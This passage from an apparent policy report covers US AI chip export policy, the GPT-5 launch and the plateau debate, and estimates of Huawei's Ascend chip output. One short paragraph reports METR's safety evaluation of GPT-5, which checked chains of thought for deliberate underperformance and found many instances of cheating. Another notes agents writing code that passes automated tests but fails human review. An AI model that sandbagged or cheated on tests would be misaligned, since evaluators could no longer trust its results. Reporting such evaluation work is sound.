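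Buyers also have to replace their chips every few years, and the largest buyers have the most to gain from switching, because rewriting software costs about the same however many chips run it. Suppose Huawei can one day offer chips equal to Nvidia's for 20% less. A data centre company replacing $3 billion of Nvidia chips would save $600 million, enough to pay for a great deal of reprogramming. A hospital replacing $1 million of chips would save only $200,000 and would probably stay with Nvidia. Dependence on Nvidia is therefore weakest among the largest customers, who matter most to the chip market.

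The best reply is that dependence does not have to be permanent to be useful. If Huawei is two years behind, American sales in those two years deprive it of revenue and outside programmers who would improve its software. American suppliers also keep some power over customers who need their updates and replacement parts. But the more openly Washington uses that power, the more reason customers have to buy some chips elsewhere. Carnegie's proposal to use chips as leverage therefore works against the aim of making American technology the world's default.

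### Would friendly buyers have gone to Huawei?

Sacks's main example was Malaysia, which had announced an AI system running on Huawei chips. He said the repeal of Biden's restrictions had come "just in time", and Malaysia later distanced itself from the announcement, according to Bloomberg reports cited by TrendForce. This shows that a friendly country was at least considering Huawei. But the AI Diffusion Rule never took effect, so nobody knows how many buyers its caps would have driven away. It is also unclear whether Malaysia changed its mind because American chips had become easier to get, since BIS had just warned the world against using Huawei's Ascend chips.

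Many buyers would not have noticed the caps, because small orders needed no licence. The limits would mainly have affected large data centres, and Huawei was poorly placed to supply them. Sacks's estimate of at most two years was about chip design, as The Japan Times reported, but Huawei could not make enough chips even for Chinese buyers. In 2025 a government that could not get 100,000 Nvidia chips would probably have had to wait or build something smaller.

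But Sacks was worried about a future in which "Huawei is everywhere when we used to have the market to ourselves". By November 2026, Huawei and other Chinese companies had expanded aggressively in Europe and Latin America, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft*. The United States had never enforced the caps, so repealing the rule did not keep Huawei out of foreign markets, though Huawei might have grown faster if the caps had taken effect.

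### Could Chinese companies rent the exported chips?

Sacks thought people exaggerated the danger of smuggling. In a speech quoted by TweakTown's *White House AI czar says China is only 3-6 months behind*, he said that AI chips come in server racks eight feet tall and weighing two tons, and that it is easy to verify they are where they should be. But smugglers had already fooled inspectors, as Allen told Congress in April, so verification is harder than Sacks suggested.

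His answer also does not address rented chips. A Chinese company can send its training data to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model on American chips there and download the finished weights. The chips never move, so a location check would not detect this. BIS's guidance of May 2025 warned companies about such uses, but it relied on what the law firm Reed Smith (2025) calls catch-all controls, which apply when an exporter knows about a forbidden use. A cloud company that asks its customers few questions may not know. The AI Diffusion Rule's caps would have limited the problem indirectly. BIS did not broadly restrict large-scale renting by companies from China and other restricted countries until November 2026, in the rule that revoked the AI Diffusion Rule.

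Supporters of exports can reply that renting is better for the United States than the alternatives. An American or allied company earns the money, can watch for suspicious activity and can cut the customer off, and Chinese engineers keep using Nvidia's software. These arguments are good if the aim is market share, but they do little to answer someone who wants to deny China computing power because AGI may be close. A customer can train a model as well on rented chips as on owned ones, and keeps the model after being cut off. Even the America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*, which supports the export programme, calls for strict security rules to keep cloud computing from adversaries.

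### What the export programme had delivered by late 2026

The Commerce Department launched the American AI Exports Program on 21 October 2025, 90 days after Trump's order, as the law firm Baker Botts recorded. From April to June 2026, the program accepted proposals from groups of companies, which had to offer complete packages of hardware, data tools, models, security and applications. They submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026).

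On 16 November 2026 the department approved the first 33 groups for the programme, which it had by then renamed the American SI Exports Program, for "Super Intelligence". *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reported that American officials will offer foreign buyers a "menu" of packages, and that the packages buyers choose will get faster export reviews, diplomatic help and priority referrals for federal financing. Nineteen companies, including Microsoft and IBM, lead the 33 groups. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* notes that selection brings government support but is not an export contract. Almost 16 months after Trump's order, the programme had produced a list of sellers, but no foreign customer could yet have bought an approved package.

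The department also announced a second route, to open on 30 November, for groups formed around a single foreign deal. These groups need to supply only the parts that the deal requires. This route is more practical, but it weakens the argument that exports make customers dependent on American AI, since a customer who buys only American chips can run DeepSeek's models on them.

It will also be hard to tell whether the programme causes any exports. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) accepted the programme's logic but warned that it could approve deals that companies would have made anyway. Salesforce, a business software company that leads one of the approved groups, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. CNAS (2025) had advised the government that December to spend public money only on strategically important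 exports that the market would not deliver, and to concentrate on "swing markets" where companies invest too little. Sales in those markets would be better evidence of success than another Salesforce contract in a country where the company already does business.

The programme is meant to make foreign customers depend on American technology, but this will take years because they still have to choose packages, build data centres and train staff. If AGI arrives as early as 2027, most of that dependence will come too late to affect who builds it first.

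## GPT-5, August 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, fifteen days after the AI Action Plan made exporting American AI a general policy. The launch went badly, and many people, including White House officials, took it as a sign that AGI was not near. But GPT-5's abilities were close to the existing trend. Those who saw a plateau were mostly wrong about the speed of progress, though they made better points about competition between AI companies and the limits of larger training runs.

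### What people expected

The name GPT-5 raised expectations. In *GPT-5: a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people*, Wildeford recalled that GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, GPT-3 could follow some instructions and GPT-4 could ace a bar exam. GPT-4's release in March 2023 had also frightened people. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* recounts that the release coincided with an open letter, signed by Elon Musk and others, calling for a six-month pause in the most advanced AI research.

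Some people expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. When OpenAI released it, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, told journalists that using it felt like talking to "a PhD level expert in any topic", according to Fortune's *GPT-5 is finally here* (2025). He also called it a "significant step" towards AGI, which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Altman had predicted that AGI would arrive during Trump's presidency, according to *Is AI hitting a wall?* by Heikkilä, Bradshaw and colleagues in the Financial Times (2025).

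### What went wrong at the launch

OpenAI sold several models under the name GPT-5, and a program called a router decided whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model answered each question. The router did not work properly at launch, but even a working one would have made GPT-5 hard to judge, because two people who tried it on the same day could have tested very different models without knowing it. The researcher Ethan Mollick, quoted in Willison (2025), pointed out that GPT-5 ranked first on one index of AI models at its highest reasoning setting but below the older GPT-4.1 at its lowest.

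OpenAI also set tight usage limits and removed older models from ChatGPT. Many users missed GPT-4o, which was warmer and flattered them more. Newport reports in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* that more than 4,000 people signed a petition for its return within days. OpenAI soon restored it, and Altman admitted that the company had "totally screwed up some things on the rollout" (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*).

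These product faults are weak evidence of how fast AI was improving. Altman's claim that OpenAI had better models but lacked the capacity to offer them is more relevant. If he was right, a chip shortage had held back their release, and OpenAI could build better models than the best one available to the public. Altman had an obvious interest in saying this, but an unreleased OpenAI system did reach a gold-medal score that month in an international programming contest for school students.

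### How capable was GPT-5?

GPT-5's early test results were modest. It did about as well as OpenAI's own o3 on several coding tests and much worse than Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, according to *GPT-5 is no slowdown* in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. Princeton researchers found that GPT-5 was consistently in the middle of the field but cheaper and faster than its rivals.

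GPT-5's best result was a METR time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes (137 minutes) at 50% success, a new record. METR's figures at the time were 110 minutes for Grok 4 and 92 minutes for o3, which OpenAI had released 113 days before GPT-5. GPT-5's result was slightly above the 134 minutes expected from extrapolating from o3 at METR's long-run doubling time of 207 days, and below the 159 minutes expected at the 143-day doubling time METR found among 2024 models. The horizon for 80% success grew less, from 20 minutes to 25.

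METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, called GPT-5 "somewhat above-trend". This fits the calculation if o3 was already above the long-run trend and GPT-5 stayed about as far above it. But GPT-5 fell short of the fastest forecasts, scoring about 75% on SWE-bench Verified, the test of software repairs, while "AI 2027" had expected 85% by that summer.

METR measured GPT-5 again in January 2026, using more long tasks and new testing software. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives GPT-5 a horizon of 214 minutes, over 50% longer than the original estimate of 137 minutes, although the model had not changed. METR noted that its new estimates generally fell within the old ones' margins of error. In March 2026 it corrected its statistical method, which lowered recent models' values by up to 20%, so GPT-5's revised horizon may be as low as 171 minutes. GPT-5's original estimate therefore should not be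 compared with a newer model's score on the revised tasks.

METR tested GPT-5 mainly to check whether it was dangerous. It concluded that neither GPT-5 nor slightly improved versions were likely to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research or by copying themselves beyond human control. Low scores would not show that GPT-5 was safe if it had deliberately done badly, so METR used AI to review its chains of thought. The review suggested that GPT-5 had probably not done so, but it also found many instances of cheating (METR, *Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025).

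In the same report, METR gave two reasons to doubt that test scores translate into useful work. When METR tried an AI agent on real software tasks, it often wrote code that passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a human review. In a randomised trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025, although they believed the tools had made them faster. Although neither result was about GPT-5, they help explain how a model could be on trend and still disappoint people who used it at work.

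The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score, covers a wider range of abilities. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 a score of 125.8, o1 a score of 142.3 and GPT-5 a score of 150. GPT-5 was therefore 24 points above GPT-4 but only 8 above o1, which had come out eight months earlier. The gain over o1 works out to nearly 12 points a year, somewhat below the rate of about 15 that Epoch AI estimated for the period after April 2024. The improvement seemed modest to people who compared GPT-5 with the models of the previous winter, but it should have seemed very large to those who had not looked closely at a model since GPT-4.

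### Why OpenAI did not build a bigger model

In pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, OpenAI had used about 100 times more computing for each earlier GPT than for the one before. Continuing the pattern would have taken about 10^27 operations for GPT-5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. OpenAI did not attempt a training run of that size. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 probably took less computing to train than GPT-4.5.

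Epoch AI's explanation is that reinforcement learning had become a better use of computing power. As a rough illustration, Epoch supposed that OpenAI spent $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training, the later stages that include reinforcement learning. With the new methods for reasoning models, the same $2 million of post-training would give similar performance after only $20 million of pretraining. OpenAI could have applied these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments, data and time, and it was under pressure from competitors.

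These savings apply to the final training run. Epoch AI thought GPT-5 had probably taken more total computing to develop than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's projected spending on research computing had risen from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

Post-training will soon require a lot of computing if companies keep expanding it. Epoch AI cited an estimate that companies could increase the computing used for post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training in the example above would use as much computing as pretraining after four months and ten times as much after eight. Epoch AI expected this source of fast improvement to last little more than another year and GPT-6 to need more computing than GPT-4.5. Its analysis suggests that part of the recent speed was temporary, but it does not support the claim that progress had stopped in August.

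### Sacks's "Goldilocks" post

David Sacks, Trump's AI czar, published a long post on X on 9 August, as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* reported. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reproduces the full text. Sacks wrote that "Doomer narratives were wrong", referring to the prediction of a rapid take-off in which the leading AI improves itself, leaves all others behind and soon becomes far more intelligent than people. He called the actual situation "Goldilocks", neither too hot nor too cold.

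Sacks's post fits the plateau reading only because he described AGI as overhyped. He praised "strong improvement in quality, usability, and price/performance" and did not say that progress had stopped. He referred to "the latest releases" without naming GPT-5.

His main evidence was that the leading models had similar scores and that companies kept overtaking each other, which he thought should be impossible in a rapid take-off. This observation held up well. Epoch AI counts 17 changes of leader between February 2024 and June 2026, or about one every seven weeks. But a take-off is supposed to begin when AI can do most AI research by itself, and "AI 2027" did not expect that until 2027. Close competition in 2025 showed that no take-off had happened yet, which few people disputed. The lead would also change often if several companies were improving quickly, because each new leader has to beat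 the last.

Sacks also thought that models were becoming specialised in personality, coding or mathematics, instead of one model becoming all-knowing. GPT-5 was a poor example of this, since OpenAI had just combined its fast and reasoning models in one product.

Sacks was pleased that five American companies were competing at the frontier, because he feared an alliance of corporate and government power more than AI escaping human control. *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025), published in Fortune, says it is unclear which five he meant. Sacks conceded that the market could shrink to a few companies after the investment boom. Competition reduces the risk that one company controls everything, but it does not make any company's model safer, and it may encourage all of them to hurry.

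Sacks claimed, without giving a source, that open-weight models offered 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost. He said that China had "gone all-in" on such models, and he wanted more American companies to release them, as OpenAI had done that week. If his figures were right, they suggested a close race with China, because the Chinese companies he described were giving away most of the capability that American companies were selling.

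Finally, Sacks predicted that start-ups would build specialised applications on top of general models, while people would set the goals, supply the context and check the results. He concluded that predictions of mass unemployment were "as overhyped as AGI itself". METR's finding about code that failed human review supports his description of 2025. It is weaker evidence about later years, because the amount of work a model could do between checks was growing quickly.

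Another White House official, Sriram Krishnan, went further, writing on X that the idea of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". He promised to explain this separately but did not define "imminent". If he meant within a year, his statement was reasonable, since GPT-5 showed roughly what OpenAI could sell. But the people he was criticising mostly spoke of AGI in 2027 or later, and one company's choice to release a cheap, fast model could not prove them wrong.

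### Marcus's case against scaling

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, had criticised large language models for years. Two days after the launch, in *GPT-5: Overdue, overhyped and underwhelming* (Marcus, 2025), he attacked OpenAI's new model, and in early September he reached a much larger audience through The New York Times. Marcus (2025), in *The Fever Dream of Imminent ‘Superintelligence’ Is Finally Breaking*, argued that AI companies had bet on an unproven hypothesis. They believed that training on ever more data with ever more hardware would eventually produce AGI. Marcus countered that the "scaling laws" behind this belief merely describe past trends and can fail like any other trend. He gave three examples of failure:

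- xAI had trained Grok 4 with 100 times as much computing as Grok 2, and it was only moderately better.
- Llama 4, from Facebook's owner Meta, was much larger than its predecessor, and most people considered it a failure.
- GPT-5 showed "decisively that scaling has lost steam".

GPT-5 is the weakest of these examples, because OpenAI had probably not scaled it up. When critics pointed this out, Marcus replied that GPT-5 was surely larger than GPT-4. He added that if OpenAI had chosen not to build a bigger model, it must have known that bigger models were no longer worthwhile. This is a better argument than the one in his essay. A researcher at Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI had been alarmed to find GPT-4.5, its largest model, worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

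But the argument shows only that pretraining had become a worse investment than reinforcement learning. Companies could keep improving their models by spending on reinforcement learning, as they had since o1, but Marcus wrote as if fast progress would end with pretraining.

He also cited GPT-5's mistakes in simple mathematics, counting and old riddles. Many of these came from questions that people had designed to trick it, such as a famous riddle with one detail changed. The examples show that a model can fail unexpectedly, which matters for a bank or a hospital, but they are weak evidence of how often it fails on ordinary questions.

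Marcus considered the chance of AGI by 2027 "remote". At about the same time, he suggested in an exchange on X that AGI was 8 to 15 years away, between 2033 and 2040. That is probably much sooner than readers of his essay about a breaking "fever dream" would have guessed.

### Replies to the plateau reading

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argued in *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* that R1 and GPT-5 were both good models, but that people had overrated R1 in January and underrated GPT-5 in August for similarly superficial reasons. The public greatly underestimated what R1 had cost and greatly overestimated what GPT-5 had cost. DeepSeek had also offered a pleasant free app, whereas OpenAI had annoyed its users. Few people had seen a reasoning model at work before R1, but by the time GPT-5 came out, o1 and o3 had already provided most of the improvement since GPT-4.

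Nvidia had lost 17% of its value in a day after R1, but two weeks after GPT-5 its shares were close to a record high. The Financial Times found that investors cared more about ChatGPT's rapidly growing revenue than about AGI, so the high share price does not show that they expected AGI.

Mowshowitz also explained that many users noticed so little progress because they asked simple questions that GPT-4o already answered well, and a more intelligent model could not do much better on those. Altman had told reporters that chatbots were "not going to get much better" while the underlying models were "still getting better at a rapid rate". Mowshowitz took the first half of that remark to mean that casual conversation left little room for improvement, rather than as an admission of a plateau. On this view, people who used the more expensive versions to write software or do mathematics were better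 placed to judge the progress.

Transformer's first article after the launch said that GPT-5's "underwhelming launch" was no reason to relax. A week later, Transformer was more worried about the political consequences. *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* argued that successive releases had helped officials understand how fast AI was advancing, and that OpenAI had undone much of this by giving a famous name to a minor improvement. It suggested that OpenAI might have avoided the confusion by calling o3 "GPT-5". Transformer feared that Sacks and others would now have a "false sense of security".

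There is some evidence that this was happening, though it is one person's anecdote. Dave Kasten, who works on AI policy, said that people in Washington who barely used AI kept asking him what would happen now that GPT-5 had failed. Dean Ball, who had just left the White House, disagreed with Sacks and Krishnan. He thought the best models had improved more between April 2024 and April 2025 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and that people who saw a slowdown were "fooling themselves".

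Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, did not change his forecast. At the end of August he wrote that things were "pretty well on track" for powerful AI that a company could build by the end of 2026 and run in many copies in 2027, though he added that there were many reasons it might not happen. Mowshowitz said he would be very surprised if Clark were right, partly because another Anthropic forecast was already failing. Dario Amodei had said in March that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months, and Mowshowitz put the actual share at about 40%. Mowshowitz's own loosely held best guess for AGI was 2031, a few years before Marcus's range, although the two disagreed strongly about what GPT-5 meant.

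A researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, responded more moderately. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered his estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%. He did not think progress had slowed, since METR's time horizons had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, faster than the historical average. But he had thought progress might beat the trend and bring horizons to eight hours by then, and it had not.

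### What happened to the scores afterwards

The first successors to GPT-5 brought moderate gains. METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a margin of error from 75 to 350 minutes, and called the result on-trend. In METR's revised measurements of January 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes, about 50% longer than GPT-5's 214 minutes.

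The best score on the ECI rose from 150 in August 2025 to 167 in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. That is about 16 points a year, compared with 12 a year between o1 and GPT-5, so any slowdown around August 2025 was short.

Progress in mathematics was greater. On Tier 4, the hardest level of Epoch AI's FrontierMath test, the best model solved about 5% of the problems in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% in September 2026. The two scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch AI published a corrected set in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The errors may have lowered the earlier score, but they cannot explain much of the change. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, the best model of July 2025 would have solved only about 9% of the rest.

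These results contradict the claim that AI had reached a plateau. They don't refute Marcus's narrower claim about bigger models, since companies may have achieved much of the gain in other ways. They also don't establish that AGI has arrived or that Clark's date was right, because mathematics, with its checkable answers, is only a narrow test of the powerful AI he forecast.

### Did GPT-5 influence the policy on chip exports?

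The table shows the policy conclusions that people drew in August and early September 2025.

| Who | View of AI progress | Policy conclusion | Chip exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacks | No rapid take-off; AGI is overhyped | Keep competition strong and release more American open models | Not mentioned |
| Krishnan | Imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong" | None stated | Not mentioned |
| Marcus | Scaling has lost steam | Regulate AI companies and fund other kinds of research | Not mentioned |
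| Transformer | Progress is still rapid | Keep preparing for transformative AI | Opposed the H20 deal in a separate article |
| Mowshowitz | Progress is still rapid | Plan for AGI | Keep the controls on China |
| Clark | On track for powerful AI | None stated | Not mentioned |

Sacks and Marcus both thought the new models made AGI look less imminent. Marcus called for laws on deepfakes, cybercrime, copyright, mental health and energy use, while Sacks worried that the government and AI companies would together turn content moderation into censorship.

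The Financial Times article by Heikkilä and colleagues came closest to linking GPT-5 to chip exports. They wrote that suspicions of a slowdown were "already starting to feed into US trade and tech policy", then described Sacks's post and reported that Trump had struck a deal on H20 sales soon afterwards. According to unnamed analysts, Washington no longer considered AGI a risk and had turned to making American chips and models dominant. The only expert they named on this point, Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, said the administration's policy probably stemmed from a different belief about how likely a sudden take-off was. He did not attribute that belief to GPT-5, and the article cites no official who connected the launch to the chip sales.

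The dates also suggest that GPT-5 did not cause the decision to allow H20 sales. Nvidia had announced on 14 July, more than three weeks before the launch, that the government would license the chip. By 8 August the licences were stuck in a backlog at the Bureau of Industry and Security. The only new element after the launch was the government's 15% share of the revenue. White House technology staff reportedly did not vet that proposal, so their opinion of GPT-5 can hardly have shaped it. Mowshowitz, who opposed the sales, also wrote that Sacks and his allies "were already determined to go down this path" and that GPT-5 was merely their latest talking point.

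GPT-5 could still have influenced later decisions, though nobody in the administration is on record as citing it as a reason to sell China more chips. A few days after the launch, Trump said he might let Nvidia sell China a weakened version of its newest chip, Blackwell. In *AI #130*, Mowshowitz called Washington's false impression of GPT-5 a big worry "on the chip and general political front".

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) argued explicitly that a plateau in AI progress could justify looser chip controls. It appeared in February 2026, after Trump had approved sales of the much stronger H200, and does not mention GPT-5. It reasoned that a strict blockade makes sense if superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses people at all intellectual tasks, is only a few years away and requires the best chips,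 because the United States would then get there first and gain a permanent advantage. But according to the article, scaling seemed to have "hit a wall", and the leading models had become hard to tell apart. In that case, controls would mainly deprive American companies of their largest foreign market and leave it to Chinese chipmakers.

The article openly assumes that AI progress had stalled, but this was already doubtful. METR's new measurements, published a month earlier, showed no sign of a stall. The conclusion also doesn't follow as easily as the article suggests. For example, the China hawks' military case for export controls does not depend on superintelligence. And if models are becoming interchangeable, the number of chips a country has to run them matters more to its economy and army, which is a reason to be careful about selling chips to a rival.

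A Brookings article in January 2025 cited DeepSeek's rapid progress as evidence that chip controls did not work, while another in February 2026 cited slow progress as a reason to relax them. Brookings publishes the views of individual authors, so its articles need not agree.

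## How many AI chips Huawei can make, and how good they are

Officials who defended selling American chips abroad, such as Bessent and Sacks, often described Huawei as a strong competitor. Huawei's strength depends on how many chips it can make and how much computing each one does. Estimates of its 2025 output range from 200,000 to 805,000 chips, partly because people counted different things.

### Dies, chips and H100-equivalents

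A factory prints many copies of a chip design on a silicon wafer and then cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, combines two dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in one package. A million dies can therefore make at most 500,000 910Cs. The older 910B uses one die.

Because chips also differ in speed, Epoch AI's 2026 study of Huawei converted them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's arithmetic speed by that of Nvidia's H100. This measure does not account for memory, software or the links between chips. The Ascend 950, which Huawei introduced in 2026, counts for about 0.5, and the 910C for about 0.8. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire, 2025), a study for the Council on Foreign Relations, similarly put the 910C at 80% of the H200, which has the H100's arithmetic speed but better memory.

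### Wafers and yield at SMIC

SMIC cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, uses for the finest patterns. SMIC instead builds up each pattern in several passes with older machines, which is slower and riskier. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep roughly this twofold advantage until 2030.

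Huawei can partly compensate with bigger dies, but a bigger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the yield, meaning the share of dies that work, is:

yield = e^(−*D* × *A*)

Here *D* is the number of defects per square millimetre and *A* is the area of the die. SMIC's real yields are secret, so Epoch AI assumed for illustration that 70% of Huawei's phone chips, which measure 137 square millimetres, work. The table applies the defect rate this implies to Huawei's AI chips, each of which needs two dies.

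| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Area of one die | 665 mm² | 400 mm² |
| Dies on a 300 mm wafer | about 80 | about 143 |
| Yield | 18% | 35% |
| Working dies per wafer | 14 | 51 |
| H100-equivalents per wafer | about 6 | about 13 |

On these assumptions, the 950 is the weaker chip but gives more than twice as much computing power per wafer. McGuire noted that Huawei's 2026 chips were less powerful on paper than the 910C and took this as a possible sign that SMIC was struggling. He may be right about SMIC, but a company with a limited number of wafers could also sensibly choose a weaker chip to get the most computing power from them.

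Huawei could use large dies in the 910C because many of them came from TSMC, which made them for Huawei in breach of export controls. In the SemiAnalysis report *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) counted more than 2.9 million of these dies and expected Huawei to run out by about the middle of 2026. They thought SMIC could then take over production. They estimated that SMIC's capacity for advanced chips would be 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. The 2025 estimate is close to the figure of 50,000 that Allen had given Congress.

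Patel and colleagues also wrote that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for "millions of Ascend die per month". That is too high, because 20,000 wafers hold only about 1.6 million dies of the 910C's size, including defective ones. At the 18% yield in the table, 20,000 wafers a month would give about 3.4 million working dies a year, enough for 1.7 million 910Cs. That is still more than the 1.5 million chips of all types that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so wafers were probably not the tightest limit on production.

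### The shortage of HBM

Memory was the tightest limit on production. Patel and colleagues estimated that Chinese companies had bought 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. Samsung shipped 7 million in the month between the US announcing its controls, in December 2024, and enforcing them. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million are enough for about 1.6 million chips.

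Chinese factories could not replace this stock quickly. Patel and colleagues expected Changxin, the leading Chinese producer, to make only about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They thought Huawei could have made more than 5 million if it had enough HBM for all the dies SMIC could make.

Huawei responded by designing a chip that does not need HBM. The Ascend 950 comes in two versions that use the same dies. The 950PR, which went into mass production early in 2026, probably uses a cheaper and slower kind of memory that Changxin already makes in large amounts. The chip can read 1,600 gigabytes a second from memory. The 950DT, due in the last quarter of 2026, has faster memory and can read 4,000 gigabytes a second. When running a model with 70 gigabytes of weights for a single user, the 950PR can generate at most 23 tokens a second and the 950DT at most 57,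 the same as Nvidia's H20.

The 950PR is better at processing prompts than generating answers. A chip can process all the tokens of a prompt together, so it reads each weight from memory once and uses it many times. A company can use 950PRs for prompts and save its scarce HBM chips for generating answers.

Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 output from the memory available for each type of chip. The last column converts its numbers into H100-equivalents.

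| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 375,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 344,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| **Total** | | **1,500,000** | **879,000** |

Epoch AI's total for Huawei is 880,000 chips, of which only about a seventh use Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, Nvidia would produce almost 200 times as much computing power as Huawei.

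Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports the 750,000 figure as Huawei's production target, not its actual output. Epoch AI called its smuggling estimates highly speculative. It based them on unexplained jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and an assumed price of $15 a gigabyte.

### The estimates compared

In June 2025 the US Commerce Department told Congress it estimated that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. MEXC News' *Huawei’s aggressive AI chip target threatens Nvidia’s market dominance* relays a Bloomberg report from September that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, twice as many as in 2025, and up to 1.6 million dies for all its Ascend chips. The two numbers for 2026 are consistent. The 910Cs would use 1.2 million dies, at two each, and the other 400,000 would be enough for the 100,000 units of a successor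 that Huawei also planned, if each contained four.

The most recent count is from the market research firm IDC, reported by Baptista and Pan in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. The next table shows what each estimate measures.

| Estimate | Date | What it counts | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department, cited by McGuire | June 2025 | AI chips made in China | 200,000 | – |
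| Bloomberg, via MEXC News | September 2025 | 910C chips | about 300,000 | 600,000 planned |
| Bloomberg, via MEXC News | September 2025 | Dies for all Ascend chips | – | up to 1.6 million planned |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | All Ascend chips | 805,000 | under 1 million without more foreign HBM |
| McGuire, median case | December 2025 | Huawei AI chips | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, high case | December 2025 | Huawei AI chips | 800,000 | 2 million |
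| McGuire, high case | December 2025 | Computing power relative to Nvidia's | 5% | 4% |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | All Ascend chips | 800,000 | 1.5 million |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | Computing power relative to Nvidia's | – | under 4% |
| IDC, cited by Baptista and Pan | October 2026 | Huawei chips shipped in China | over 300,000 in the first half | 572,000 in the first half |

SemiAnalysis's stockpile of 2.9 million TSMC dies shows how much a large number can shrink when converted:

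1. Two dies go into each 910C, so 2.9 million dies are enough for 1.45 million chips.
2. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of packages work, which leaves 1.16 million.
3. Each 910C counts for 0.8 of an H100, so together they equal about 930,000 H100s.
4. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in 2026, equal to 23 million H100s, or 3.9 per chip. The whole stockpile is therefore worth about 240,000 of Nvidia's 2026 chips, roughly two weeks of production.

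The Commerce Department's estimate was almost certainly too low as a count of finished chips, since IDC found that Huawei shipped over 300,000 in the first half of 2025 alone. It may have been more accurate as a count of chips with dies made in China.

McGuire appears to have misread SemiAnalysis. He wrote that it expected Huawei to complete only 200,000 to 300,000 chips in 2025, but SemiAnalysis had forecast 805,000 for that year. Its much lower figure was for the 910Cs Huawei could make with Chinese HBM in 2026. McGuire also called 800,000 chips in 2025 a very aggressive assumption, double the highest public estimate, although SemiAnalysis had already published a slightly higher one. The mistake makes his median case too low, but his main conclusion still holds because even his high case gives Huawei only about 5% of Nvidia's computing power.

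To meet Epoch AI's forecast for 2026, Huawei would also have to make about 930,000 more chips by December, after shipping 572,000 in China from January to June. This is possible, because Tom's Hardware expected full-scale shipments of the 950PR to begin only in the second half. If Huawei falls short, its computing power will be an even smaller percentage of Nvidia's than Epoch AI forecast. The top of Epoch AI's uncertainty range for that percentage is 6%.

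Although Huawei's output is a small share of Nvidia's, the equivalent of 880,000 H100s is about 430 times what DeepSeek used for V3's main training run. Huawei can supply enough chips to train many models of V3's size, but not enough to match American companies that buy millions of better chips.

### How the gap may change by 2030

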